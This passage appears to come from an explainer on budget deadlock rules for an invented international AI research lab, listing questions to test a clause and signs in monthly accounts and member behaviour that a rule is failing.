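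- Which member is better off in month 12 than in month one? If there is one, it has no reason to settle.
- Does a limit in money really limit what the members are arguing about, or could the lab do twice as much research with the same chips?
- Do the lab's leases and power contracts allow the cuts that the clause requires?
- What happens to each line on the day the members finally agree?
- Who decides that a project counts as safety work, and who pays that person during a deadlock?

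A clause can do well on most of these questions and still work badly in one kind of deadlock. Rule A, for example, does fairly well on the question about the draft but leaves security €25 million a month short of what the director thinks it needs.

### Signs that a rule is failing

Most failures show up in the lab's monthly accounts well before anything stops. In the invented lab, the first figure to watch is the cash balance. If it falls by much more than €250 million in a month without a large bill, either a second member has stopped paying or the lab is spending above its limits. Contributions that arrive a few weeks later each year are an earlier sign of the same trouble.

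Repeated votes for small additions, like those the OSCE needed, are another sign that a limit is wrong. If the invented lab's board has to approve two additions to the same line in one year, the limit for that line should change at the next agreed budget.

A protected team can have enough money and still have many vacancies. If the lab has money for 1,000 safety staff and employs 850, somebody should find out whether the director is slow to hire or whether good candidates do not want to join a lab in deadlock. If the chip-hours labelled as safety work double in a month, that should trigger the checks on mislabelled research.

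The members' behaviour also shows how the rule is working. A board that stops holding emergency meetings has probably got used to the old budget, and so has a government that starts calling last year's amounts "the budget" in its own documents. If a director's drafts give less and less money to the lines that one member dislikes, that member may already be using the rule without having blocked anything.
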